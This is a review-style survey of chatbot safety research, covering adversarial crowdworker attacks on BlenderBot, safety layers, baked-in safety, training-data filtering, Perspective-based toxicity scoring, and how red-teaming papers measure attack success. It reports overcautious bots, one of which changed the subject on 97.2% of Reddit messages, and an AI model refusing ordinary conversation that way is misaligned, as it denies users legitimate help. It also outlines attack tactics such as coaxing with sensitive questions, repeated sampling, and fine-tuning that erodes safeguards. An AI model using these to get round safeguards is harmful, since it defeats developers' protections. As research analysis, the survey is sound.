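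This was early evidence that context matters, though Gao and Huang (2017) had already tried to use context in *Detecting Online Hate Speech Using Context Aware Models*. They labelled 1,528 comments from Fox News discussions and kept the surrounding threads and articles. Dinan and colleagues extended the idea to two-person conversations in which workers deliberately tried to fool a classifier. Their method probably exaggerates how often context matters, because the workers were looking for replies that a classifier trained on isolated messages would miss.

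Findings differ on how much context matters for ordinary comments. Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020), in *Toxicity Detection*, showed 250 random Wikipedia comments to two groups of raters, only one of which saw the previous comment. The verdict changed for 13 comments, or 5.2%, and in a larger experiment context gave classifiers no clear benefit. On Reddit, however, Yu, Blanco and Hong (2022), in *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection*, found that context changed human judgements of most comments and significantly improved classifiers. They were also trying to identify counter speech, which is presumably hard to recognise without seeing the hate it responds to. The average matters little to an attacker who can choose the conversation and so pick a case where context makes the difference.

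### What the gains prove about the next attacker

The workers wrote new attacks against each new classifier, so their falling scores are good evidence of progress against these workers under these rules. But a real troll would not stop after two tries, and Tay's attackers shared instructions. At the third round's success rate of 18% per message, ten independent tries would get at least one message through 87% of the time.

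The rise in overall F1 on the attacks, from 40.6 to 55.5 to 67.6 with successive retraining, is weaker evidence. The first two classifiers each scored 0 on the next round of attacks because workers had selected those messages to fool that classifier. The final classifier faced no such round in this test, and it did slightly worse than its predecessor on the first two rounds.

The classifier trained on only one round of attacks gives a better indication of whether adversarial training carries over to later attacks. Workers in the third round were trying to fool the original classifier and a later version, so their messages had not been selected for fooling this one. It caught 22 of the 100 third-round attacks in the test, compared with 7 for a classifier trained on the same number of ordinary messages. The training did carry over, but the classifier still missed most of the attacks.

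Facebook's researchers ran a harder test in 2020, using attacks from crowdworkers they had asked to provoke chatbots directly. *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020) found that the best conversation-reading classifier from 2019 had an F1 of 48.3 on the new attacks. A newer model trained on the 2019 data scored 80.4 on the old single-message attacks but only 61.0 on the new ones. The real drop is probably larger, because 36% of the messages in the new test were offensive, compared with 10% in the old one, and a higher share of offensive messages raises F1 by itself.

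Training on adversarial data may not help a model with people who are not attacking it. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned workers to write questions about short passages with or without a model to fool. Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial tests, which agrees with the 2019 result, but usually did worse across 12 varied sets of ordinary questions.

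Dinan and colleagues may have stopped too early to see a wider benefit. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021), Wallace, Williams and colleagues ran 20 rounds of a task in which a model decides whether a statement follows from a passage. Ordinary data gave better results for the first four rounds, but by the end, models trained on adversarial data made 26% fewer errors on a test that experts had written without trying to fool a model. This study used only ten passages, however, and its rounds may not correspond to those of Dinan and colleagues. The hate speech project offers some support, since Vidgen and colleagues found that models from later rounds also did better on HateCheck, a separate set of tests.

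The variety of attacks matters as well as their number. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) used one model to attack another and found that more successful attacks did not guarantee a more robust defender, because the attacker kept returning to similar strategies. They then rewarded the attacker for finding new ones. The programming contest had discouraged duplicates ten years earlier by splitting the points, a rule that the 2019 loop left out. Testing on unfamiliar attacks has also become more common. For example, *RvB* (2026) reports that a safety filter improved over repeated automated attacks and did better on four outside benchmarks.

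The 2019 loop has at least one well-documented connection to current red teaming. Eric Wallace led the 20-round study while an intern at Facebook, and the study cites Dinan and colleagues as earlier work on the same method. Later, at OpenAI, he was a lead author of *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), which describes training attacker and defender models against each other. Other links are weaker. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) only lists the 2019 paper among its references. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022) describes the same cycle of attack and retraining for a classifier that detects descriptions of injury.

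## Facebook's Bot-Adversarial Dialogue and its safety recipes, 2020

In 2020, Facebook's researchers let crowdworkers attack chatbots directly, whereas the 2019 crowdworkers had attacked only a classifier. Xu and colleagues argued that developers who want a bot to withstand provocation should collect provocations from conversations with it. They called their data Bot-Adversarial Dialogue and used it to compare most of the known methods for making a chatbot less offensive.

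With the new target, workers could write whatever they liked, and an attack succeeded when the bot wrote something offensive. In one test conversation, BlenderBot, the chatbot that Roller and colleagues had built, answered the question "Do you have a least favorite country?" by saying that it lived in the US and hated it there. The question contains nothing offensive for a classifier that checks only users' messages to flag.

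### Fourteen turns of coaxing

Workers had to talk naturally with a bot while trying to goad it into an unsafe reply. Each conversation lasted 14 messages, seven from each side. After every reply, the worker estimated how many people would find it unsafe: almost nobody, less than 10%, less than half or more than half. Three other workers then checked the labels. The 2019 task asked only whether a message was acceptable between strangers, so the new scale added a measure of how widely a reply would offend. People still disagreed a good deal. When a separate group sorted the messages by type of offence, their agreement on whether a message was offensive at all was 0.53 on Krippendorff's alpha.

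Seven of the ten bots were versions of BlenderBot. Some bots had no protection, and others had one of the safety measures described below. One spoke in a deliberately hostile style, and almost 90% of its replies were offensive.

The finished collection had 5,784 dialogues and 78,874 messages. About 40% of the messages were offensive, and the bots wrote roughly a third of those. Workers got at least one offensive reply in 79% of the conversations. The team named its conference paper after the data, calling it *Bot-Adversarial Dialogue for Safe Conversational Agents* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2021). DeepMind's researchers reused the data in 2022.

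Xu and colleagues also studied what made the workers successful. Many began by swearing at the bot, which was of little use because existing classifiers already caught profanity. New instructions suggested asking open questions about sensitive subjects instead. The odds that a worker's own message was offensive then fell by about 30%. The odds of an unsafe reply doubled according to the workers, but rose by only about 20% according to independent raters. The lower figure is more trustworthy because the new instructions may have made workers quicker to call a reply unsafe.

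Bots replied offensively to about a third of offensive messages but to only 12.9% of inoffensive ones. This seems to contradict the previous result, but the inoffensive messages included greetings and small talk, so their average is weak evidence of how well a carefully chosen question works.

Workers also improved with practice. Within a conversation, the odds of an unsafe reply rose by about 15% with each message, so they were about five times as high for the last reply as for the first. Xu and colleagues believed that workers were discovering the particular bot's weak points. The bots' habit of copying their input may also have contributed, since there was more hostile text to copy by the end of a conversation. Workers also got slightly better from one conversation to the next, and those who did well at their first attempt were more likely to do the task again. The researchers therefore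 recommended specific instructions, long conversations and letting people repeat the task.

### Grading a bot that has a filter

The main test used 180 hostile dialogues, 30 from each of six bots. Each bot being compared wrote the next reply to the same dialogues, and three people judged whether each reply was acceptable.

Xu and colleagues chose not to use a classifier to grade bots that already had a classifier as a safety layer. If the same classifier is used for filtering and grading, the bot's score will be perfect, because the safety layer has already replaced every reply the grader would flag. If the classifiers are different, the score depends largely on how similar they are. Either way, offensive replies that the safety layer and the grader both miss are not counted.

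They did use classifiers to grade bots without a safety layer, and one result shows how relying on those grades alone could make a bot seem much safer than it was. They trained a small bot to speak in a chosen style. On Reddit conversations, the calm style cut the share of replies that a classifier flagged from 16.1% to 3.8%. But in the hostile dialogues, people found 60.0% of the calm bot's replies acceptable, compared with 62.2% when the bot had no set style. The results may differ partly because the people on Reddit were not trying to break a bot.

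Safety scores alone would also favor a bot that answers every message with "I don't know how to respond," even though it would be boring and useless. To measure engagingness, the researchers collected ordinary, friendly conversations with each bot. They then showed crowdworkers one conversation with a protected bot and one with plain BlenderBot, and asked which speaker they would prefer for a long conversation.

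| Version of BlenderBot | Acceptable replies, hostile dialogues | Preferred to plain version | Changes of subject, ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.0% | – | – |
| Safety layer, 2019 classifier | 78.2% | 55% | 4.9% |
| Safety layer, newer classifier | 87.2% | 45% | 2.6% |
| Safety layer, trained on the new dialogues | 94.4% | 47% | 0.3% |
| Topic avoidance only | 73.3% | 37% | 8.0% |
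| Topic avoidance and the best safety layer | 96.6% | 51% | 4.8% |
| Baked-in safety, added by fine-tuning | 75.6% | 46% | 0.0% |
| Baked-in safety, from the start of training | 68.3% | 45% | 0.0% |

Only one preference in the table, the 37% for topic avoidance, differs from an even split by more than chance would explain. Xu and colleagues concluded that a bot can be much safer and about as engaging. That conclusion is fair for friendly conversation, but the comparison hardly tested the best safety layer, which was triggered for only 0.3% of replies. Users who wanted to discuss something difficult would have triggered it more often and might have liked the bot less.

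### The safety layer

When the safety layer's classifier flags the user's message or the bot's intended reply, the bot gives a canned reply instead. In the main experiments, this reply changed the subject to one of 1,087 harmless topics. For example, when a user talked about taking people's things in the park, BlenderBot without the layer said that sounded like a lot of fun, while the bot with it suggested talking about Cheetos.

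Plain BlenderBot gave about 81 unacceptable replies in the 180 dialogues. Adding a safety layer with a classifier trained on older data reduced the number to 23, and training the classifier on the new dialogues as well reduced it to 10. Adding topic avoidance brought it down to 6, though a difference of four replies could easily be due to chance. When asked whether it would kill someone if nobody could see, BlenderBot answered that it didn't know if it could do it, and even the best safety layer let that reply through.

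Like the final scores of 2019, the 94.4% figure is based on attacks aimed at other systems. No worker could attack the best safety layer during data collection.

The low rate of interruptions in ordinary chat is more encouraging. In 2019, adversarial training had made the classifier more likely to flag harmless small talk. The new data may have avoided this because its safe examples were harder to classify. About 60% of the messages were safe, and the safe ones came from the same hostile conversations as the offensive ones, so a classifier could not succeed just by telling friendly chat from attacks.

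### Why the classifier improved

Training on the new dialogues raised the classifier's F1 on them from about 61 to 80.8. Neither a larger classifier nor extra machine-labelled examples had made much difference. The table compares three classifiers of the same size.

| Training data | F1, attacks from 2019 | F1, new dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| Older data | 85.9 | 60.7 |
| Older data and new messages, without context | 81.9 | 78.3 |
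| Older data and new messages, with context | 83.9 | 80.8 |

The new messages added 17.6 points even when the classifier was not given the surrounding conversation, and including the conversation added another 2.5. Xu and colleagues concluded that the adversarial element mattered more than the multi-turn one. The smaller role of the multi-turn element is well supported, because in further tests one earlier message gave nearly all the benefit of context, and five were no better than three.

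The adversarial nature of the new messages may not explain the whole 17.6-point gain. The messages also came from the same source as the test, and bots wrote half of them, whereas people had written the older labelled examples. A classifier trained on friendly conversations with the same bots might have gained some of those points too. Dinan and colleagues had collected ordinary offensive messages in 2019 to separate these effects, but the 2020 study had no such comparison. Scores on the older tests fell by one or two points, so the improvement was specific to conversations like those in the new data.

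An outside test suggests that the classifier still made limited use of context. For *On the Safety of Conversational Models*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021) collected about 11,000 replies that were harmless on their own, some of which became unsafe in context. Facebook's new classifier did best of the existing tools they tested, but its F1 on the unsafe replies was only 61.8, compared with 48.1 for random guessing. A classifier trained on their own data scored 84.7, though it had seen similar examples in training. They suspected that a classifier learns to ignore the conversation when most unsafe replies in its training data are recognisably unsafe on their own. The small gain from context in Facebook's experiment fits that explanation.

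Sun and colleagues also found that BlenderBot was safer overall than two rival chatbots but tended to agree with toxic users. They thought this might come from its training in empathy. Xu and colleagues had seen the same tendency in plain BlenderBot, which agreed when told that old people were gross.

### Baking safety into the bot

Facebook released its models openly, so anyone who downloaded the bot could remove its safety layer. The layer also made the system harder to share and more expensive to run. Xu and colleagues therefore tried to train the bot to respond safely without one, a method they called baked-in safety.

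Facebook's researchers ran a safety classifier over the training conversations. When it flagged either the last message or the reply the bot was supposed to learn, they replaced the reply with a change of subject. In one example, someone wrote that they hated everyone and asked if that was acceptable. The original reply was "I accept that I hate you too." The new one suggested talking about Party City, an American chain of party shops. After training on the altered data, the bot needed no classifier at run time.

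The first attempt was overcautious. A small bot with 400 million parameters, trained this way from scratch, changed the subject so often that its replies in friendly chat overlapped less than half as much as usual with what people had actually said. Starting again would have been expensive, so the researchers adjusted the ratio of subject changes to normal conversation in the fine-tuning data. This restored the bot's ability to converse and kept flagged replies on Reddit down to 0.2%.

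Among the full-sized bots, the one trained from scratch to change the subject did so 97.2% of the time on Reddit conversations, although a classifier had flagged only about 30% of Reddit examples in a related experiment. It never changed the subject in ordinary chat with people, and in the hostile dialogues it did worse than the version that learned to change the subject only in fine-tuning. It may have learned to recognise Reddit's style better than hostility.

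The choice of safe reply affected how engaging the chatbot was. Crowdworkers preferred plain BlenderBot by 60% to 40% over a version trained to apologise for not knowing what to say, but had no clear preference when the safe reply changed the subject. Neither kind of reply tells users what was wrong with their message.

Baked-in safety helped less than the safety layer. The bot fine-tuned with a classifier's guidance gave acceptable replies 75.6% of the time, compared with 87.2% when the same classifier checked each message. Xu and colleagues recommended further work on baked-in safety to close the gap.

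### Avoiding whole topics

Facebook also tried keeping the bot away from contentious subjects, as Microsoft had done with Zo. Xu and colleagues chose politics, religion, drugs, medical advice, and sexual content and relationships. Offensive language was not their only concern, since bad medical advice can be polite and a political opinion can upset people without being abusive.

Zo's rules had matched particular words. Facebook instead trained a classifier to detect subjects such as politics and religion, using Reddit communities devoted to each subject. It then tested the classifier on 131 conversations in which pairs of crowdworkers discussed an assigned subject. The F1 score was 88 for politics and 87 for religion, but only 45 for sexual content and relationships, probably because people talking about dating use different language from the explicit communities in the training data. The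 ordinary safety classifier flagged fewer than 10% of the same messages, so the two classifiers detected largely different things.

Topic avoidance alone raised acceptable replies from 55.0% to 73.3%, but people found the bot less engaging. This loss disappeared when the researchers combined topic avoidance with a safety layer, and they could not explain why. They preferred the safety layer for deployment.

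### Filtering the training data, then and now

The oldest remedy is to remove offensive text before training. Xu and colleagues tried this in two ways on a small bot. One removed any Reddit exchange in which the classifier flagged either message, which left 70% of the data. The other removed every author with more than 12% of posts flagged, which left 30%. Without filtering, the classifier flagged 15.9% of the bot's replies on Reddit. Removing exchanges reduced this to 5.8%, while removing authors reduced it only to 11.1%, despite discarding more data. Much of the toxic language evidently came from people who were usually civil.

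Xu and colleagues nevertheless warned that filtering could not be enough, because a bot that has never seen abuse has no example of how to answer it, and these bots tended to copy or agree with whatever users wrote. The researchers did not test this by putting their filtered bots through the hostile dialogues. The closest comparison was DialoGPT, a chatbot whose makers had removed offensive Reddit communities from its training data. Only 52.8% of its replies were acceptable, a slightly lower share than plain BlenderBot's, but the two bots differed in many other ways.

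Better evidence came in 2025, when Li, Chen and colleagues (*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*) trained language models with a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, up to a quarter of the total. The 4chan text came from /pol/, the board whose users had attacked Tay. The researchers then tried several ways of making the trained models less toxic. One was steering, which finds the direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to toxicity and pushes the activity away from it as the model writes. The table shows how toxic the models' responses to prompts about minority groups were, as scored out of 100 by Perspective API, an automatic rating service.

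| Treatment after training | Clean data | 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt asking for respectful language | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on preferred replies | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Before any treatment to reduce toxicity, the model trained partly on 4chan data was more toxic than the model trained on clean data, but after every treatment it was less toxic. Li and colleagues' explanation is that a model trained on little toxic text doesn't separate toxicity cleanly from other ideas, so efforts to suppress it miss part of it and damage other things. With steering, the benefit was greatest when about a tenth of the data came from 4chan and shrank beyond that. Strong steering also made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, so the result for weak steering is more useful. The models were small,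 and a classifier scored their toxicity, which is a real limitation given the 2020 results with the calm bot.

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect with harmful requests. They gave all their models the same safety training, then fine-tuned them on harmless mathematics problems, which is known to weaken such training. Attacks succeeded 38.8% of the time on the model trained on unfiltered web text and 43.8% of the time on the model trained only on its safest part. Adding harmful text that another model had rewritten with explanations and context lowered the rate to 33.6%. Adding dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request lowered it to 25.1%.

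The refusal dialogues closely resemble baked-in safety. In both methods, a classifier finds the harmful text and the researchers turn it into an example of a safe response. The resemblance alone doesn't show that Maini and colleagues took the idea from Facebook. Their version is also more informative, because the assistant explains what is wrong with the request and may offer an alternative, whereas BlenderBot would have proposed a new topic.

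In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), several of the same researchers varied when the rewritten material entered training. They found that models which saw only safe text throughout were the least safe of the four groups when generating text in the standard way, before any further training. The safest models saw only safe text for the first 20% or 60% of training and the rewritten material after that. The study used the same kind of model and much of the same data as *Safety Pretraining*, so it extends the earlier result more than it independently confirms it.

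Filtering works much better when the aim is to keep a model from learning about a subject. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, studied open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Facebook had faced the same problem of a removable safety layer, but the harm here was more dangerous: help with biological weapons. The researchers removed documents containing two or more terms from a list on that subject, about 8% of the total in their strictest version, and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. The filtered models did far worse on questions about the removed material and about as well on everything else. They still lacked most of this knowledge after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text, whereas safeguards added after training had usually failed within a few hundred steps.

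When the researchers gave a filtered model a passage containing the answer, it could still use the passage. An attacker who can supply the right documents therefore gets around the filter, but already has much of the information the model would have provided.

O'Brien and colleagues also tested models from *Safety Pretraining* and found that the filtered ones were not consistently harder to corrupt. They suggest that the difference depends on what the filter is meant to remove. Detailed scientific knowledge comes from a small number of documents, and a model that was not trained on them cannot easily reconstruct it. Being rude or going along with a bad request takes no special knowledge, so a model can learn it from almost anywhere, including the user's own message. They present this as speculation, but it fits all these results. If they are right, the 2020 warning applies only to filtering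 out behaviour, which was all that chatbot researchers were trying to do.

Researchers now treat filtering out dangerous knowledge separately from filtering to shape a model's character. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) makes this distinction, and calls filtering the safer option for knowledge with both harmless and dangerous uses because safeguards added after training are still unreliable. Developers still remove offensive material too. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering sexual content and personal data out of the training text, then training a separate copy of the model on safety examples and combining what it learned with the main model's abilities. On the evidence from 2025, the filter is unlikely to make such a model much harder to provoke, so most of its resistance has to come from the safety examples.

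## RealToxicityPrompts and the habit of scoring harm by classifier

Xu and colleagues had people grade the chatbots in their main test, which covered 180 replies per bot. In the same year, *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) used a classifier instead, which made it practical to collect 25 continuations for each of about 100,000 prompts. Google and DeepMind were using the test by 2021. Most red-teaming papers now rely on an automatic scorer to decide whether an attack worked, so the scorer's mistakes affect their results.

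### How the test works

Gehman and colleagues, at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, tested models that only continue a piece of text. To get realistic openings, they took sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They scored each sentence with Perspective API, a free service that Google's Jigsaw unit had trained on comments from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites. Perspective returns a number from 0 to 1, meant as the probability that a comment is toxic. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion.

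RealToxicityPrompts took 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the toxicity scale and used the first half of each sentence as a prompt. Scored alone, about 22,000 of the prompts were toxic (0.5 or more) and 77,000 were not. Half of the full sentences were toxic, so more than a third of the non-toxic prompts must have come from sentences with an offensive ending. Those prompts probably lead to toxic text more often than randomly chosen harmless openings would.

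Each model wrote 25 continuations per prompt, of up to 20 tokens each, and Perspective scored them all. If $s_{ij}$ is the score of continuation $j$ of prompt $i$, and there are $N$ prompts, the first metric is

$$\text{expected maximum toxicity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_j s_{ij}$$

The second metric, toxicity probability, is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scores 0.5 or more. The example below has three prompts with four continuations each.

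| Prompt | Scores of the continuations | Highest | Any toxic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10, 0.62, 0.05, 0.30 | 0.62 | Yes |
| B | 0.08, 0.40, 0.22, 0.12 | 0.40 | No |
| C | 0.91, 0.10, 0.70, 0.55 | 0.91 | Yes |

Expected maximum toxicity is the average of each prompt's highest score, (0.62 + 0.40 + 0.91) / 3, or about 0.64. Toxicity probability is 2 out of 3, or 67%, although only 4 of the 12 continuations are toxic.

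Both metrics depend on the worst continuation, so a model that is rarely toxic can still score high. If every continuation had a 2.6% chance of being toxic, 48% of prompts would produce at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries. The name of the first metric is also a little misleading, because a score of 0.9 rather than 0.6 means that the classifier rates the text as more likely to be toxic, not necessarily as more severe.

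### Toxic text from harmless openings

Gehman and colleagues tested five models, counting CTRL twice because it can imitate different kinds of source.

| Model | Expected maximum, toxic prompts | Expected maximum, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 90% | 60% |
| GPT-2 (small) | 0.75 | 0.51 | 88% | 48% |
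| GPT-3 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 87% | 50% |
| CTRL, web style | 0.73 | 0.52 | 85% | 50% |
| CTRL, Wikipedia style | 0.71 | 0.49 | 82% | 44% |

GPT-3 was more than a thousand times as large as the version of GPT-2 tested, but their toxicity scores were almost the same. Gehman and colleagues thought the training data might explain this, since OpenAI had designed GPT-3's data to resemble GPT-2's. Perspective classified 4.3% of the documents in GPT-2's training data as toxic.

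The researchers then tried to make GPT-2 less toxic. Banning a list of rude words lowered its toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts only from 48% to 43%. Further training on non-toxic documents lowered it to 23%. PPLM, which uses a toxicity classifier to steer the model as it generates text, lowered it to 17%.

Gehman and colleagues checked Perspective against their own judgement on two samples of 100 texts. They agreed with it on 88% of the texts written by people but on 80% of those written by GPT-2. They also warned that such classifiers overestimate the toxicity of sentences that mention a minority identity, such as "I'm a gay man". They wrote that the classifier's biases limited any conclusion about a method for reducing toxicity.

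### Lower scores and more false alarms

A year later, in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind reduced the scores almost to zero and asked people whether the text had improved. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on web text and combined three remedies. They removed training documents that Perspective scored above a threshold, keeping only 22% in the strictest version. They also used a separate classifier to check the model's output, allowing up to four attempts to produce something clean, and applied PPLM.

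On non-toxic prompts, the original model had a toxicity probability of 44%. The strictest training filter lowered it to 17%, the output check alone to 5%, and the two together to 1%.

People then rated 300 continuations from each version. The average human ratings also improved, in much the same order as Perspective's, so the remedies did make the text less toxic. But Perspective's high scores became unreliable. When it scored a continuation from a strongly detoxified model above 0.75, people usually judged the text harmless. Of the continuations from the most heavily filtered model that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay".

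As detoxification makes a model's output less toxic, a larger share of the texts a classifier flags will be harmless, even if the classifier gets no worse. According to *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), Jigsaw normalised the scores on a dataset that was half toxic. In such a dataset, a score of 0.9 should mean a 90% chance of toxicity. If only 2% of a model's continuations are toxic, the same score means a chance of about 16%, because harmless texts far outnumber toxic ones. Developers who keep lowering the score may then only be teaching the model to avoid words that the classifier scores as toxic.

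Filtering also did harm that Perspective could not measure. Welbl and colleagues compared the models' loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The strictest filter made the model about as bad at this as an unfiltered model a third of its size. The original model predicted sentences about male and female actors equally well, but the filtered models did worse on those about women. Their predictions also worsened more on text about minority ethnic groups than on text about European Americans. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) came to a similar conclusion, and both teams found the same problem with African-American English.

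Welbl and colleagues proved that loss can also miss this kind of harm when a filter is applied to a model's output. If the filter lets any text through with probability at least $\varepsilon$, it cannot raise the loss on a text of $n$ tokens by more than $\ln(1/\varepsilon)/n$ per token. A filter could therefore block 99 of every 100 texts about actresses while raising the loss on a 100-token text by at most 0.046 per token. By comparison, the strictest training filter had raised loss by 0.17 even on the least toxic web pages.

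### Perspective's changes and its closure

Researchers kept using Perspective despite these warnings. *GLaM* (2021), which introduced a large Google language model, adapted its toxicity test partly from Welbl and colleagues and kept both the prompts and Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied the service. Of these, 61 used it to evaluate language models, including in red teaming, and 29 used it to filter training data. Perspective was free, took about a tenth of a second per request and eventually covered 18 languages. Once enough papers had used it, newcomers needed it to compare their results with earlier ones.

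Many developers used Perspective both to filter a model's training data and to grade the finished model. If Perspective wrongly rates a group of texts as toxic, the filter removes them from the training data. The model then will not produce such texts, so it will score well despite the error. Welbl and colleagues filtered with Perspective because it most closely matched the grader. Xu and colleagues had avoided a similar circularity in 2020.

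The scores also changed over time because Jigsaw retrained Perspective, not always telling users. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect by rescoring old text. The number of prompts in RealToxicityPrompts scored as toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676. On HELM, a public benchmark that was only about six months old and covered 37 models at the time, 24 models changed rank for toxicity, although only 13 of the scores had changed. One OpenAI model rose from 35th place to 23rd with the same outputs. The expected maximum toxicity for UDDIA, a recent detoxification method, fell from 33.2% to 23.6% within months of publication, so comparing a new method with the published figure would have overstated its improvement by almost ten points.

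Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day and offers no help with moving to another tool. Jigsaw attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone tool of this kind. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can use these to check a new classifier against Perspective, but they won't be able to get a Perspective score for a model released in 2027.

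### What red-teaming papers count as harm

Red teamers now mostly use other scorers, but many still take their idea of harm from earlier work. Two researchers read 76 red-teaming papers from major conferences for *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026). Five papers developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. Another 23 took a definition from earlier work and 18 left it to the scoring model, with some papers doing both. Fifty-three papers reused an existing list of harms to look for. These lists included ones from Perspective, Facebook's 2019 build-it-break-it work and Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, which is direct evidence that red teamers inherited categories from chatbot safety research.

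The review covers papers labelled as red teaming that its search found by June 2025. It may miss company reports, preprints and work on jailbreaks under other names.

To see how much the choice of evaluator matters, Wan and colleagues had eight evaluators score the same responses. They used 520 harmful requests, two attacks (GCG and refusal-direction ablation) and two Meta models (Llama 2 and Llama 3). One author labelled the 1,040 responses to GCG by hand and counted 48 as successful attacks.

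The simplest evaluator counted any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success. Three others were classifiers: Meta's Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's moderation service and one from *HarmBench* (2024), a standard test for red-teaming methods. The remaining four used GPT-4o to judge responses on a scale or with a yes or no, with or without written criteria for harm. The table gives the results for GCG.

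| Evaluator | Success, Llama 2 | Success, Llama 3 | Successes missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% | – | – |
| Refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% | 7 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 3 | 20 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | 35 | 45 |
| GPT-4o, scale | 4.6% | 4.6% | 16 | 16 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no | 4.4% | 5.2% | 10 | 12 |
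| GPT-4o, scale, with criteria | 6.3% | 6.2% | 7 | 24 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, with criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 9 | 8 |

The measured success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. Llama 2 was more vulnerable than Llama 3 according to the HarmBench classifier but less vulnerable according to OpenAI's service, and the human labels showed little difference between them. The HarmBench gap could be due to chance after correcting for the number of comparisons, but the OpenAI gap was statistically significant.

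The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of Llama 3's 26 labelled successes, 14 of which were responses to requests for misinformation such as fake news. OpenAI's service wrongly flagged 34 of Llama 3's responses, and 32 of those were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. The service received only the response, so a refusal could be flagged because it mentioned a bomb.

Some of the disagreement was about what to count as a success. When a model agreed to explain how to make a bomb but gave a recipe for sauce, the human label was failure, but a search for refusal phrases would probably count it as a success. Wan and colleagues distinguish between doing what the request asked and producing something that could cause harm, and most evaluators mix the two in unstated proportions. The cutoff also matters. One GPT-4o judge scored harm from 1 to 5, and the measured success rate was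 4.6% if a score of at least 3 counted as a success but 1.3% if only a 5 did.

The human labels reflect one person's judgment under one set of rules, so they are a reference point rather than the truth. The models are old, and the requests come from a single dataset. These limits don't weaken the finding that evaluators disagree about identical text, but the disagreement could be larger or smaller for a current model.

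Wan and colleagues also tried a toxic-language classifier, the kind of tool that had been standard in 2020. It flagged 3 of the 1,040 responses and none of the 48 successes. Toxicity scoring was designed for models that insult people, and it is nearly useless for finding harmful instructions written in inoffensive language, which is what most of the successes contained.

### When two success rates can be compared

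Comparisons between attacks can be unfair even with a perfect scorer. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a 2023 claim by Huang, Gupta and colleagues that an attack called Generation Exploitation succeeded on 89% of prompts and GCG on only 31%. Generation Exploitation drew 392 responses to each prompt and kept the most promising one, while GCG drew only one. If each try has a 1% chance of working, at least one of 392 tries will succeed 98% of the time.

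The researchers then measured the effect of retries alone. They repeated part of the experiment on two Llama 2 models, with 49 responses at each of 49 settings. The success rate for a single response stayed at about 20% except at the most random settings, so the high figures came mainly from combining randomness with many attempts. In another test, they asked Llama 2 each of 160 supposedly harmful questions 50 times without a jailbreak and got at least one success for 83% of them. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study by Chu and colleagues had reached 88% on the same model. A complicated attack should at least do better than repeating the question, though these two figures are only roughly comparable because the studies used different judges.

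*RealToxicityPrompts* may also compare methods using different numbers of continuations. Gehman and colleagues wrote that they drew only 10 continuations per prompt for PPLM, because each took 14 seconds, yet they presented its results as if all methods had 25. If PPLM's 17% was calculated from 10 continuations, the figure for 25 could be as high as 37%, which would make PPLM much less effective than further training on non-toxic text.

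Some of the 160 questions were also hardly harmful, such as one asking for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten questions about political activities against OpenAI's policy and found that answering would clearly break it in only one case. A model may therefore get a high attack success rate by giving helpful answers to the other nine.

Scorer errors can also create a difference between two equally safe models. If the true success rate is $\alpha$, the expected measured rate is

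$$\text{measured rate} = \text{TPR} \times \alpha + \text{FPR} \times (1 - \alpha)$$

The scorer's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of successful attacks that it catches, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half of the time on each of two models and the scorer is 80% accurate on both, but the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if the TPR and FPR are 76% and 16% on the first model and 90% and 30% on the second. The scorer's overall accuracy would not reveal this difference. They recommend reporting its errors separately for each model and each attack. Their argument does not apply to red teaming that only aims to find examples of model failures.

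### The case for automatic scorers

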